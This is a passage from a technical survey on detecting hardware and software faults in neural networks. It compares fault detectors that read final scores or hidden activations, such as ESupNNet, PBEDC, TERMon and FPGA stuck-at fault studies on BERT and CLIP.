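The precision figures are hard to convert into false alarm rates. Geissler and colleagues describe their faulty and fault-free data as balanced at about 2:1. If two-thirds of the test cases were harmful, the figures for Yolo on Coco would imply a false alarm rate of about 8%. But the paper also reports true negative rates of 99.6% to 99.8% for the individual fault types, which suggest a much lower rate.

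The decision tree also did better than the neural networks the team tried on the same features. For Yolo on Kitti, when the detector had to name the exact type of fault, the tree had a precision of 97.3% and a recall of 99.1%. A network without hidden layers reached 86.0% and 95.7%, and one with three extra layers reached 91.7% and 95.1%.

### Two to four features are nearly enough

To find out how many features the tree needs, Geissler and colleagues ranked the features by how much each helped separate the training examples. They then trained new trees on the best feature alone, on the best two, and so on, and accepted the smallest tree that kept at least 95% of the original precision and recall. Performance stayed almost flat while they removed hundreds of features, then dropped abruptly. On average, two to four features from two or three layers were enough.

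Keeping 95% of the precision can still mean many more false alarms. For Yolo on Kitti, precision fell from 97.4% to 92.0%, so the share of alarms that were false tripled, from 2.6% to 8.0%. RetinaNet's precision fell much less.

The team repeated the search many times, excluding the combinations already found, to see which layers kept reappearing. One of the chosen layers was almost always among the last in the network, because a detector that watches only earlier layers misses faults in later ones. SSD was an exception, since most of its harmful faults arose early. A high percentile worked best in the late layers, especially in the shallower networks, where a peak has fewer layers through which to spread to other quantiles. The smallest sum did little to help find peaks in the networks that set negative activations to zero, which were all except Yolo.

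The other chosen layer was usually in the first half of the network and helped to recognize bad pictures and tell them apart from memory faults. The late layer alone might be enough to detect hardware faults, but Geissler and colleagues always trained their trees on both kinds of problem.

The most useful hidden signals come from close to the final scores, because a harmful fault must reach the answer and, in a deep network, tends to spread on the way. This weakens the argument that a detector must catch a fault before later layers blur it. A detector that monitors only two layers gives little information about where a fault arose.

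Reading hidden layers adds more running time than reading final scores. The random forest that reads CLIP's or BERT's softmax values adds less than 0.1%. The reduced quantile detectors, which read hidden layers, added 0.3% to 1.6% to the running time of the object detectors, 10.7% to that of ResNet-50 and 53.8% to that of AlexNet. ResNet-50 and AlexNet do less computation than the object detectors, so the same extra work is a larger share of their running time. On every network, the reduced quantile detectors were more than 10% faster than feature-map tracing.

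Adding up the values in a damaged feature map can produce infinity or NaN, which happened in 0.2% to 5.1% of cases. This does little harm, since the detector can raise an alarm when the sum is invalid.

### Checking with known inputs

For an ordinary input, a detector can only check whether the signals look plausible, because it has no correct values to compare them with. Perturbation-based error detection and correction (PBEDC) avoids this problem by running a few test inputs whose correct values the builder has saved. Any difference from the saved values indicates a fault, however plausible the new values look, so the method needs no trained classifier.

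The choice of test inputs strongly affects how many bit flips are detected. The PBEDC experiments used CLIP with the RN50 encoder and 16-bit floating-point weights. For CIFAR-10, PBEDC ran 1,200 random pictures through the fault-free model and saved the softmax values. It then injected 1,000 random bit flips, one at a time, and recorded which pictures' softmax values changed. The ten pictures affected by the most flips became the test set. This set detected more than 95% of new flips, and five pictures detected more than 93%. Randomly chosen pictures detected fewer than 60%. Results on Mini-ImageNet were similar.

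An older self-test compares only the predicted class. When the developers chose and checked the test pictures by predicted class alone, they detected fewer than 20% of the bit flips, because most flips shift the softmax values slightly without changing which is largest. This method mainly detects flips in the most significant bits, such as the high exponent bits, whereas comparing softmax values can reveal flips in every position. The few flips that PBEDC missed changed no predictions.

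PBEDC can detect a persistent fault before it changes an answer, but it cannot protect against a transient fault that disappears before the next test. The developers suggest running ten test inputs for every 10,000 ordinary ones, which adds about 0.1% to the computation but could let thousands of corrupted answers through between tests. An exact comparison requires the hardware and software to produce identical values on every fault-free run. If rounding varies, the builder has to allow a tolerance, and faults with the smallest effects go undetected.

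The saved values can also help repair the model. If each weight carries a parity bit, which records whether its number of 1s is odd or even, a parity check can identify the damaged weight. The system then flips that weight's bits one at a time until a test input produces the saved values again. In the developers' tests, this corrected all the single-bit errors that PBEDC detected.

PBEDC can compare values from any point in the network, but these tests used softmax values, the network's final scores. The tests show that these scores are far more informative than the predicted class, but they don't establish whether values from hidden layers would be more informative than the scores.

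### Comparing signals on the same faults

The fairest way to compare signals is to record all of them during the same injected faults. *Silent Data Corruptions in AI Systems* (Jiao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares hidden signals this way, using ten vision models and four fault models. The paper's own method, Dr. DNA, records the activations of randomly chosen neurons during fault-free runs. During later runs, it combines three measures into one score: how unusual each neuron's value is, how far the layer's overall distribution has moved, and whether any value lies outside its earlier range. If the score passes a threshold partway through a run, the system stops it.

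| Hidden signal | Detection rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activation patterns | 20% | 39% |
| Distance between activation distributions | 16% | 38% |
| Smallest and largest activation | 73% | 7% |
| All three measures in Dr. DNA | 95% on average | 3% |

The smallest and largest activations contribute most to detection, which agrees with the peak shifts that Geissler and colleagues found. The two overall comparisons did worse than guessing, if the false positives are a share of the clean runs. Activations vary widely between ordinary pictures, which probably hides a change in a few values. The study includes no detector that uses final scores, so its results can't settle the main question.

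Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into language model training and tracked two signals, one from the model's output and one internal. Some faults caused small spikes in the training loss, which measures the error in the model's final predictions, but normal training can cause similar spikes. Faults at another point caused abrupt jumps in the largest attention logits, the internal scores that determine how strongly one word draws on another. They consider such jumps strong evidence of corruption because these scores normally change smoothly. The two signals responded to faults in different places, which is a reason to watch both.

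*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, on software mistakes. Its benchmark has 5,556 examples from fine-tuning seven small language models, with and without faults such as a wrong attention mask. A detector using measurements from inside each component of the model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, between 0.826 and 0.909. It beat four earlier techniques that monitor the model as a whole, for example through its loss. However, the detectors differed as well as the signals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the signals. A programming mistake that lasts for a whole training run also leaves more evidence than one flipped bit does in a single answer.

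No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to train the same classifier on both final scores and hidden activations from the same hardware faults. Comparing results across papers can mislead. With ResNet-50, the quantile detector had a recall of 99.4%, while the softmax detector for CLIP's RN50 encoder caught as few as 59.7% of harmful faults at a 5% false alarm rate. Yet Cano-Páez and colleagues' logit detector for ResNet-50 had an area under the ROC curve of 0.983. The three studies used different faults, number formats and test images, any of which could explain the differences.

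A builder can run the missing comparison between final scores and hidden quantiles with little extra work, because one fault injection run can save both. Training the same kind of forest on the scores, on the quantiles and on both would show what each adds at a fixed false alarm rate. The builder should also count the misses by the layer where the fault struck, since an average could hide a part of the network that the signals do not cover.

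A system can also check the two kinds of signal in sequence. *EPSILON* (Khalil and Hoque, 2025) uses a network with extra classifiers attached to intermediate layers. If any of these classifiers is confident enough, the system accepts its answer without further checks. Otherwise, it compares statistics of each layer's stored weights with fault-free values. This saves computation on easy inputs, but the second check doesn't run when a fault produces a confident wrong answer. A single detector that uses both the final scores and the largest feature-map sum from a late layer would avoid that gap. It would also catch many of the faults that softmax values can hide, but it would need access to the main model's internals and add some running time.

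## Choosing and sizing the classifier

Once the builder has chosen the check signals, any standard classifier can take them as input. The main candidates are logistic regression, single decision trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks. They differ in which patterns they can separate, how easily a person can follow their decisions, how much training data they need and how long they take to run.

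### What each kind can separate

Logistic regression, which raises an alarm when a weighted sum of the signals is high enough, works badly on raw softmax values. Suppose a main model with three classes produces the clean outputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a fault produces (0.5, 0.5, 0). The faulty output lies halfway between the clean ones, so its weighted sum is the average of theirs. Any threshold low enough to flag it also flags at least one clean output. Adding the largest softmax value as a signal solves the problem, because that value is 1 for both clean outputs and 0.5 for the faulty one.

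A decision tree can separate these outputs without the extra signal by testing the values one after another, but with 100 classes this can take 100 tests. A neural network handles relations between signals more directly, because each neuron computes a weighted sum of all its inputs. One neuron can respond when the score for "6" is high compared with the score for "1".

Random forests and gradient-boosted trees both combine many decision trees. A forest grows its trees independently, whereas boosting builds each new tree to reduce the error left by the earlier ones (*Predicting Bit Error Rate from Meta Information using Random Forests*, 2020). Boosting can therefore concentrate on hard cases, but it can also fit noise if it uses too many trees.

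How much a forest gains from averaging depends on how alike its trees are. If each tree's score has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of *N* trees has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N.

*On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) uses this relationship to explain why forests are often less affected than single trees by mislabeled examples. With ρ = 0.3, five trees reduce the variance to 0.44σ² and 100 trees to 0.31σ². Adding trees cannot reduce it below 0.3σ², so beyond about 100 trees, making the trees less alike helps more.

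### Readability and training data

A single decision tree is the only one of the more flexible classifiers that is easy to read. Geissler and colleagues chose one for this reason, arguing that someone who distrusts a self-driving car's perception system because it is opaque will not trust an opaque fault monitor either.

A tree that uses only two signals could still have many branches if it is pruned lightly. To limit overfitting, the team removed branches that did not reduce the tree's average impurity by at least 0.00001 to 0.00002 per extra leaf. Splitting an evenly mixed leaf into two pure ones reduces the average impurity by half the share of training examples in that leaf. At the lower setting, such a split is therefore kept even if the leaf holds only two of every 100,000 training examples.

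The published detectors used very different amounts of training data. The random forests of Reviriego and colleagues had 4,000 to 20,000 examples, including the test data, while the neural networks of Cano-Páez and colleagues had 172,000 to 800,000. Neither team measured how performance changed with the amount of data, so these figures don't show how much each classifier needs.

### How little evidence compares them

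Almost no published studies compare classifiers on the same signals and hardware faults. In the clearest comparison, Geissler and colleagues tested one object detector and found that a decision tree beat two neural networks. Gao, Yuan and colleagues, in *Robustness against Faults in Configuration Memories of FPGA-based LLMs*, tried several classifiers on a simulated accelerator, FlightLLM, but reported only the best one for each main model, a forest for BERT and a neural network for CLIP. No study seems to compare random forests with gradient-boosted trees on hardware faults.

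*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) provides the closest comparison of classifiers, though for a different task. It tested them on the same 166 measurements of running hardware. Logistic regression was 89.8% accurate, a support vector machine was 96.2% accurate, and random forests and gradient-boosted trees were about two percentage points more accurate than the support vector machine. Logistic regression's much lower accuracy suggests that combinations of signals mattered, as they do in softmax values, but the ranking may not carry over to fault detection.

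Builders can make the comparison themselves at little cost. Fault injection is the slow part, and the same saved signals can train every candidate.

### How ESupNNet works

ESupNNet, Cano-Páez and colleagues' detector, is the most thoroughly documented neural network for this job. It relies on the main model having a typical pattern of logits for each class. It learns from examples which combinations of logits are normal, without calculating how similar the classes' average logits are.

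Half of the training examples come from harmful faults, and the rest are split equally between harmless faults and clean runs. The two ImageNet models have 800 examples per class, and the three CIFAR-10 models have 17,200.

The injected faults are milder than exponent flips in floating-point weights. The fixed-point format covers −32 to just under 32, so one flip changes a weight by at most 32. Smaller changes make extreme logits less common and corrupted outputs harder to detect.

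Cano-Páez and colleagues also rescale the logits so that the detector does not rely only on abnormal values. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range. If each output is scaled separately, the logits 12, 3 and 2 become 1, 0.1 and 0. If a fault raises the second logit to 40,000, the scaled values are 0.00025, 1 and 0. This removes the huge number, but leaves the first score unusually close to the lowest. Cano-Páez and colleagues don't specify whether they take the minimum and maximum from each output or from the whole dataset. If they use the whole dataset, one enormous logit could squeeze all the ordinary ones into a tiny part of the range.

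For the ImageNet models, the detector takes 1,000 logits and passes them through layers of 250 and 100 neurons to a single output. For the CIFAR-10 models, it takes 10 logits and has layers of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 neurons. The team made the first of these layers wider than the input because 10 logits seemed too few to condense without expanding them first, and this layout did well in their trials. The detector outputs a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if it is above 0.5.

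| Main model | Extra parameters | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | 1.03% | 95.4% | 2.6% | 0.993 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.86% | 92.3% | 3.8% | 0.983 |
| MNASNet | 0.35% | 94.2% | 7.6% | 0.982 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.32% | 93.7% | 7.2% | 0.981 |
| MobileNetV3 | 1.13% | 91.5% | 12.0% | 0.962 |

The parameter overhead for the ImageNet models is probably slightly higher than the table shows. The layers described contain 275,451 parameters, which is 1.1% of ResNet-50's 25.6 million and 1.3% of EfficientNetV2-S's 21.5 million. The published percentages would fit a first layer of 200 neurons instead of 250. The detector's share of computation is much smaller, because it uses each weight once per picture, while a convolutional network reuses its weights at many positions. ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion multiplications per picture, and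 its detector needs fewer than 300,000.

The false alarm rates are harder to interpret. Half of the examples counted as uncorrupted come from harmless faults, but in normal use nearly all outputs come from fault-free runs. MobileNetV3's combined rate is 12.0%, so its rate on fault-free runs alone could be anywhere from 0% to 24%.

Most of the clean examples also come from pictures that the main model had trained on. CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test pictures per class, but the detector's data include 4,300 clean examples per class, so at least 3,300 must come from the training set. Networks tend to be more confident about pictures they have trained on, so new pictures would probably cause more false alarms. Results from ten repeated training runs had standard deviations below one percentage point, but all ten runs drew on the same pool of examples.

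### Many flipped bits at once

Cano-Páez and colleagues also tested the detectors, which were trained only on single flips, with many flips at once. They tried 13 bit error rates from 10^−8 to 10^−2, with 100 simulations at each. For ResNet-50 with 16-bit weights, a rate of 10^−8 means about four flips, and 10^−4 means about 41,000. The table gives the accuracy of the main model and detector together, calculated from the accuracy drops they published.

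| Main model | Main model alone, no faults | With ESupNNet, no faults | 10^−8 | 10^−6 | 10^−4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | 85.2% | 85.5% | 83.9% | 69.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 99.6% | 79.8% |
| MNASNet | 91.7% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 86.2% | 77.1% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 95.1% | 90.4% | 90.6% | 80.6% | 86.6% |
| MobileNetV3 | 93.2% | 87.2% | 87.1% | 76.2% | 85.4% |

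The paper doesn't define this combined accuracy. It is most likely the share of outputs the detector judges correctly, either by accepting a correct answer or by flagging a wrong one. It can't be the share of pictures classified correctly, because flipping hundreds of bits would not raise ResNet-50's accuracy from 81.6% to 99.6%.

If so, high scores are easy to achieve at high error rates. When faults make nearly every answer wrong, a detector that always raises an alarm scores close to 100% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it scores about 90%, because a model that guesses is right one time in ten. Error rates in the middle of the range are a better test, because the main model still gets some answers right and the detector has to tell them apart from the wrong ones. At an error rate of 10^−6, the scores for MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2 fell by about 10 points.

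The results support the conclusion that training on single flips also enables a detector to catch many errors from multiple flips. Cano-Páez and colleagues make a stronger claim, that ESupNNet's accuracy doesn't drop significantly as errors increase unless the main model stops producing valid results. They reasonably attribute the 85.5-point drop to zero for EfficientNetV2-S at 10^−4 to this exception. All the outputs were NaN or infinite, and the test excluded such outputs because a simple filter can catch them. In practice, the filter would make this case harmless. But the score for EfficientNetV2-S had already dropped 16.2 points at 10^−6, and the score for MNASNet dropped 13.3 points at 10^−4.

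The paper also compares ESupNNet's 1.8-point drop for ResNet-50 at 10^−4 with a 45-point drop for a method that hides error-correcting codes in the weights. The two drops measure different things, because that method is designed to keep the main model's answers correct, whereas ESupNNet only flags wrong ones.

### Whether more classes help

Cano-Páez and colleagues' results only weakly support their suggestion that more classes make detection easier. ResNet-50, with 1,000 classes, has an area under the ROC curve just 0.001 above that of MNASNet, with 10 classes, and 0.010 below that of EfficientNetV2-S, also with 1,000 classes, so the choice of main model seems to matter at least as much as the number of classes. The CIFAR-10 models were also smaller and had only ten rounds of retraining for their new task.

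In contrast, Reviriego and colleagues found that, with CLIP's RN50 encoder, detection was much worse on the 100 classes of mini-ImageNet than on the 10 of CIFAR-10, although the main model was about equally accurate on both. But their random forest had only about 100 clean examples per class for mini-ImageNet, compared with 1,000 for CIFAR-10. More classes may improve detection when the classifier is a neural network with plenty of data, but worsen it when the classifier is a random forest with little data.

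A cleaner test would use one ImageNet model, one set of pictures and one set of faults, and train separate detectors on the logits of 10, 100 and all 1,000 classes. If the extra logits carry useful information, detection should improve with each increase.

### Unequal numbers of examples

Fault injection can produce far more faulty examples than clean ones, because the builder can rerun each input with many different faults. Gao and colleagues had 374,000 faulty examples and 10,000 clean ones for BERT. A detector that flagged every example as faulty would have been 97% accurate on that data.

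The simplest way to balance the groups is to discard examples from the larger one, but this wastes data. Geissler and colleagues instead weighted the examples in each group in inverse proportion to the group's size. With 20,000 faulty and 10,000 clean examples, each clean example counts twice as much as a faulty one in selecting the tree's tests.

For BERT, Gao and colleagues used a balanced random forest, which trains each tree on equal numbers of clean and faulty examples. Different trees draw different faulty examples, so the forest uses more of the data than a single balanced subset would. For CLIP, they created artificial clean examples with SMOTE, which picks a point between a real example and one of its nearest neighbors. This is risky for softmax values, because a point between two confident answers for different classes looks like a corrupted output. Choosing only near neighbors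 makes such points less likely.

All these methods make the detector behave as if faults were common, so its scores overstate the probability that an output is corrupted. If a detector trained on equal numbers of clean and corrupted outputs gives a well-calibrated score of 0.99, the odds of corruption are 99 to 1 in the training mix. If faults corrupt only one output in 10,000 in use, the odds for an output with the same score are about 1 to 100.

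### Size and running time

The running time of a small detector can depend more on how the software calls it than on its size. Gao and colleagues' forest for BERT had only five trees, each at most five tests deep, but it took about 0.15 milliseconds per sentence, or 3% of BERT's running time. Reviriego and colleagues' forest for the same task, probably with 100 trees, took 0.006 milliseconds. The most likely explanation is that Reviriego's team processed many inputs per call and Gao's did not. A builder should therefore time the detector with the batch size that the system will use.

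A detector that takes the main model's output scores as input can't stay small when the model has very many possible outputs. *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* points out that a language model scores tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) at every step, and that a detector would have to run for each token of the answer. With 50,000 scores as input, a first layer of 250 neurons would need 12.5 million weights.

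### Faults in the detector itself

Faults can also occur in the detector itself. ESupNNet has about 1% as many parameters as the models it protects, so roughly one in 100 random bit flips in memory would hit the detector. A transient fault there causes at most one false alarm, or one miss if the main model fails at the same time. A persistent fault is more dangerous because it can disable the detector without anyone noticing.

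The best evidence on how classifiers fail comes from malware detection. *Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran et al., 2026) simulated 453,174 faults in small classifiers that detect malware from a processor's activity counters. A fault was considered critical if it lowered the share of malware detected by at least five percentage points. On average, 5.7% of faults were critical in tree-based detectors, compared with 14.3% in detectors that compute weighted sums, such as logistic regression and neural networks.

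These percentages may make trees look safer than they are, because trees have many more places where a fault can occur. One decision tree had 3,910 places, and 3.9% of them, or about 150, were critical. A linear detector had 25, seven of them critical. If faults are equally likely in all of these places, the tree will have critical faults about 20 times as often as the linear detector. In trees, the worst faults were near the root, where they lowered detection by 19.5 points on average.

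Combining classifiers gives better protection. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues tested bagging, in which ten classifiers trained on different samples vote equally. Bagging reduced the share of critical faults in 26 of 27 comparisons, often to zero. Boosting was less reliable and increased the share in two comparisons, because it gives some classifiers more weight than others.

A random forest, like bagging, averages the outputs of many trees. One broken tree can shift the score by at most 0.01 in a forest of 100 trees and by at most 0.2 in a forest of five. These limits hold only if each tree contributes a number between 0 and 1. Some software averages stored floating-point probabilities, and flipping the top exponent bit of a stored 1.0 turns it into infinity. Counting each tree's vote as 0 or 1 avoids the problem.

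Gao and colleagues suggest running two copies of a neural-network detector, which is practical because the detector is so small, but they did not test this. For larger detectors, protecting only the most sensitive parts may be enough. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues calculated that protecting 16 of a tree's 115 components would reduce the largest drop in detection from 60.1 points to 3.3, assuming the protection works perfectly.

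Operators also need a way to notice a broken detector. In the malware study, 70.2% of faults in tree-based detectors changed the detection and false alarm rates by less than 0.1 points. Even a detector that has stopped raising alarms can appear to work, because real faults in the main model are rare. Operators can easily guard against this by regularly running a few saved clean and faulty examples through the detector and comparing the scores with its original ones.

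## How detection depends on the kind of fault

Most of the detectors described so far were trained on single bit flips in stored weights, because these faults take only a few lines of code to produce. Real hardware also fails in other places. A detector can identify a fault only by its effect on the check signals, which depends mainly on how many of the main model's values the fault changes and by how much.

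### Flips in stored weights

A flipped bit in a weight changes one whole feature map in a convolutional layer, and one value per token in a transformer layer. The size of the change depends on which bit flipped.

In *BARE-AI*, Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects detection. Their detector uses statistics of each layer's activations, such as the mean, the share of values near zero and how extreme the outliers are. It combines a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network that processes the layers in order. The table shows results for 32-bit weights.

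| Bits that flip | Accuracy of the detector | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

The accuracy for fraction bits is consistent with the other two columns only if those columns give shares of all test cases. If half of the cases were faulty, the detector missed 30% to 40% of the fraction flips. These misses are less serious because fraction flips rarely change an answer.

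The results may also be better than a deployed detector could achieve. The loss was among the most useful signals in Rahaman and colleagues' ranking, but computing it normally requires the correct answer, which a deployed system doesn't have.

### Flips in temporary activations

A flipped activation is usually harder to detect from a layer's summary than a flipped weight. In a feature map with 56 × 56 values, an error in one activation enters the map's sum once, while an error in a weight can enter it at all 3,136 positions. The next convolutional layer spreads the activation error to other feature maps, but only around the same location in the image.

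Activation flips also do less harm. Studies that Gao and colleagues review found that networks tolerate errors in feature-map memory much better than errors in weights. Most activation errors disappear when the model moves to the next input. A language model's key-value cache is an exception, because it keeps activations from earlier tokens and reuses them for later ones.

There is little evidence on how well detectors handle activation flips alone. Geissler and colleagues trained their quantile detectors on flips in weights and activations together, and the 90.6% recall for memory faults in RetinaNet covers both. No one seems to have published results for a detector trained on one kind of flip and tested on the other.

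### One flip or many

Fault injection studies usually flip one bit per run. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) gives the two usual reasons. Soft errors are so rare that two are unlikely in the time a network takes to process one input. Earlier work also found that several flips spread through a program much as a single flip does. ESupNNet's results with multiple flips agree with that finding.

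More bit flips should make detection easier, because each one is another chance to hit a high bit. Rahaman and colleagues injected random flips into ResNet-18 and ViT-B and ran 200 trials for each number of flips.

| Random flips | Accuracy of the detector | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.3% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 97.4% | 2.9% |

The trend is plausible, but the figure for a single flip is hard to reconcile with the results by bit. If random flips hit all 32 bits of a weight equally often, most land in the fraction, and the accuracies in the earlier table imply about 79% for a single flip. The false alarm rate also shouldn't fall as flips are added, because clean runs contain no flips. The team may have trained or adjusted the detector separately for each row.

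### Persistent faults and TERMon

A detector cannot tell from a single output whether a flipped weight will still be there for the next input, because the check signals are the same in both cases. But a persistent fault can be detected on any later output, while a transient fault can be detected only once. If a detector flags 60% of the outputs from a damaged model, independently each time, the probability that it misses five in a row is about 1%.

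Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, designed a detector around this difference. TERMon is a small hardware monitor that reads eight numbers during each run of an image classifier:

- the mean and the spread of the input values
- the mean activation and the share of zeros in the first convolutional layer
- the largest activation in the first fully connected layer
- the largest softmax value, its lead over the second largest, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax values are spread.

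For each class, the builder records the range of each of the eight numbers over clean runs in which the model chose that class. TERMon flags an output if any of the numbers is outside its range for the predicted class. It uses no faulty examples, so it isn't fitted to any particular kind of fault.

The test model was a small network with about 600,000 parameters and an accuracy of 84.0% on CIFAR-10. TERMon flagged 1.03% of clean test outputs. Sateesan and Dushku then flipped random bits in the model's 32-bit weights, keeping the earlier flips as they added more. They did this three times, with different random flips each time. Each cell in the table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, followed by the share of all outputs that TERMon flagged.

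| Total flips | First sequence | Second sequence | Third sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0; 1.0% | 0.0; 1.0% | 0.0; 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.0; 1.0% | 72.7; 100% | 0.0; 1.0% |
| 50 | 49.6; 66.6% | 72.7; 100% | −0.1; 1.0% |
| 100 | 49.6; 66.5% | 72.7; 100% | 0.0; 1.0% |
| 200 | 49.6; 66.6% | 73.3; 100% | 0.0; 1.1% |
| 500 | 61.8; 81.4% | 73.3; 100% | 73.7; 100% |

The number of flips matters much less than whether any of them is damaging. Ten flips ruined the model in the second sequence, while 200 did no damage in the third. TERMon flagged outputs about as often under harmless corruption as in clean runs, but in the ten harmful cases it flagged an average of 88.1% of outputs.

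Each model kept its earlier flips, so those ten cases contain far fewer than ten independent faults. The 88.1% counts all outputs of a damaged model, including correct ones, so it isn't a detection rate in the usual sense. After 50 flips in the first sequence, the model still gave the right answer for about 34% of pictures, and TERMon left about 33% of outputs unflagged. If the correct and unflagged outputs were mostly for the same pictures, TERMon caught nearly all the wrong answers, but the paper doesn't compare the two groups.

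Even the lowest detection rate is high enough to catch a persistent fault. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that if TERMon needed two flags among three consecutive outputs to raise an alarm, it would raise one within twelve outputs with at least 99% probability.

A fault can leave a trace in only one part of the network. A different detector using the same eight signals flagged 66.4% of outputs under heavy fault injection, but only 1.3% when it instead used 128 averages from the last convolutional layer. Sateesan and Dushku suggest that many barely affected signals obscured a few informative ones. A simpler explanation may be the location of the faults. If the network's filters are the usual 3 × 3, about 85% of its weights are in the fully connected layers, and a flip there cannot affect the earlier convolutional layers.

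The number format also changed the results. With 8-bit floating-point weights, all five harmful cases involved NaN, which a simple filter can catch. With 8-bit and 4-bit integers, even 500 random flips barely affected accuracy, so there were too few harmful cases to test detection.

TERMon was much weaker at detecting problems with the input. It flagged 13.6% of pictures from an unfamiliar dataset of house numbers. It flagged 16.1% of pictures altered by one attack designed to fool the model, and 1.3% of those altered by another. A detector that works well for weight faults therefore cannot replace a check on the inputs.

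### Faults in arithmetic units and programmable logic

A fault in an arithmetic unit affects whatever that unit computes, so it can disturb many layers in a single run. In Tung and colleagues' simulations, defective GPU logic mostly produced zeros and ordinary-looking numbers. A detector trained to detect the huge values caused by exponent flips may therefore miss much of the damage from a defective arithmetic unit.

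Similar faults can arise in a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be rewired by loading new data into its configuration memory. A soft error in that memory changes the circuit, rather than just a number as in ordinary memory, and the circuit stays wrong until somebody reloads the configuration.

Gao and colleagues simulated such faults in FlightLLM, an FPGA design for running language models. Their main models were BERT, which classified sentences by emotion, and CLIP, which classified CIFAR-100 images with its ViT encoder. Earlier work on FPGAs had shown that many configuration errors act like stuck-at faults, which hold one bit at 0 or 1, so the team held one output bit of one arithmetic unit at a fixed value.

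#### Why high bits and the first row matter

FlightLLM has three matrix units, each with 32 vector units. To multiply two matrices, each matrix unit works on a different row of the result, and its vector units compute different entries in that row. In one step, a vector unit multiplies 32 pairs of 8-bit integers and adds the products to get a 16-bit partial result. BERT's matrices are at least 768 values wide, so each entry of the result needs at least 24 partial results.

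A faulty vector unit therefore handles about one in 96 entries of every matrix product in every layer, while a flipped weight is used in only one layer.

The size of the error depends on which bit is stuck. If bit *i*, counting from 0, is stuck at the wrong value, the partial result changes by 2^*i*. An error in bit 0 therefore changes it by 1, and an error in bit 14 by 16,384. Over 24 partial results, errors in bit 14 can add up to as much as 393,216.

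For BERT, only the five highest bits significantly reduced accuracy when stuck at 0, and only the six highest when stuck at 1. Gao and colleagues argue that the difference arises because a bit stuck at 0 leaves results closer to zero. This doesn't hold for small negative numbers. Their high bits are all 1 in the usual format for signed integers, so forcing one to 0 moves the number far from zero.

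The matrix unit that computes the first row is the most sensitive. In BERT and CLIP's ViT, the first row belongs to a special token at the start of the input, and the final values in that row determine the classification. A fault in the first matrix unit corrupts these values directly, while a fault in another unit affects them only through the attention calculation. In CLIP, seven or eight bits were critical in the first matrix unit, depending on the stuck value, compared with four in each of the others. Within a matrix unit, it made little difference which vector unit was faulty.

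Averaged over all bit positions and both stuck values, 34.4% of faults were seriously harmful for BERT:

(5/16 + 6/16) / 2 = 34.4%.

The same calculation gives 32.3% for CLIP. These shares are much higher than the roughly one in 80 weight flips that were harmful in MobileNetV3, but the two measures differ. A weight flip counted as harmful if it changed one answer, while a stuck-at fault had to lower accuracy across a whole test set. The simulation also covers only the matrix units, so the shares don't apply to faults in the control logic or memory access.

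#### How well the detectors worked

Stuck-at faults clearly change the final scores. BERT's six emotion scores, normally close to 0 or 1, spread across the range between. CLIP's scores shifted a lot for some classes and hardly at all for others.

Gao and colleagues trained a separate detector for each main model, using only the final scores as check signals.

| Main model | Detector | False alarm rate | Missed faults |
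|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Five trees, each at most five tests deep | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| CLIP | Neural network with five hidden layers | 11.5% | 1.2% |

For BERT, this is far better than CCED's result for weight flips on the same emotion task, a detection rate of 96.9% with 5% false alarms. A fault that disturbs every layer probably leaves a stronger trace than one flipped weight. But the detector for stuck-at faults also had many more faulty examples, and its false alarm rate of 0.05% is based on a single false alarm among about 2,000 clean test outputs.

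If every alarm triggered a reload, CLIP's false alarms would cause an unnecessary reload about once every nine pictures. Gao and colleagues therefore propose reloading only after several alarms in a row, which suits a fault that persists.

The BERT data came from 187 stuck-at faults, with 2,000 outputs for each. The team used 80% of all outputs for training and the rest for testing. Unless they split the data by fault, nearly every fault in the test set also appeared in training, so the 0.1% miss rate applies to new sentences rather than new faults. The data also left out the two-thirds of faults that did little harm. Some of these could still change an occasional answer, and the results don't show whether the detectors would catch these errors.

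#### Finding the faulty unit

After an alarm, FlightLLM can find the faulty vector unit by repeating a calculation with a known result. The special token at the start of the input is always the same, so the builder can compute the first 32 entries of its row in the first matrix product and store them in advance. Each entry comes from a different vector unit, so a mismatch in the seventh entry means the seventh unit is faulty. If all entries match, the system gives the first row to another matrix unit and repeats the comparison.

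This procedure found the right unit every time in the simulation. Reloading the configuration of one vector unit would take an estimated 37 milliseconds. An operator could also run this comparison at regular intervals, as with PBEDC's test inputs, to catch faults that the detector misses.

### Software defects

A programming mistake can corrupt a model's results even on sound hardware. Repeating the computation doesn't reveal the mistake, because it happens again. A CCED detector would also miss it if the mistake was present when the builder collected the clean examples, since the detector would learn the faulty behavior as normal.

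Jahan and colleagues built DEFault++ to diagnose such mistakes while a transformer is being fine-tuned. It first checks whether a training run is faulty, then identifies the affected component and finally the cause. It covers 12 categories of fault, such as those in attention masks or position information, and 45 possible causes.

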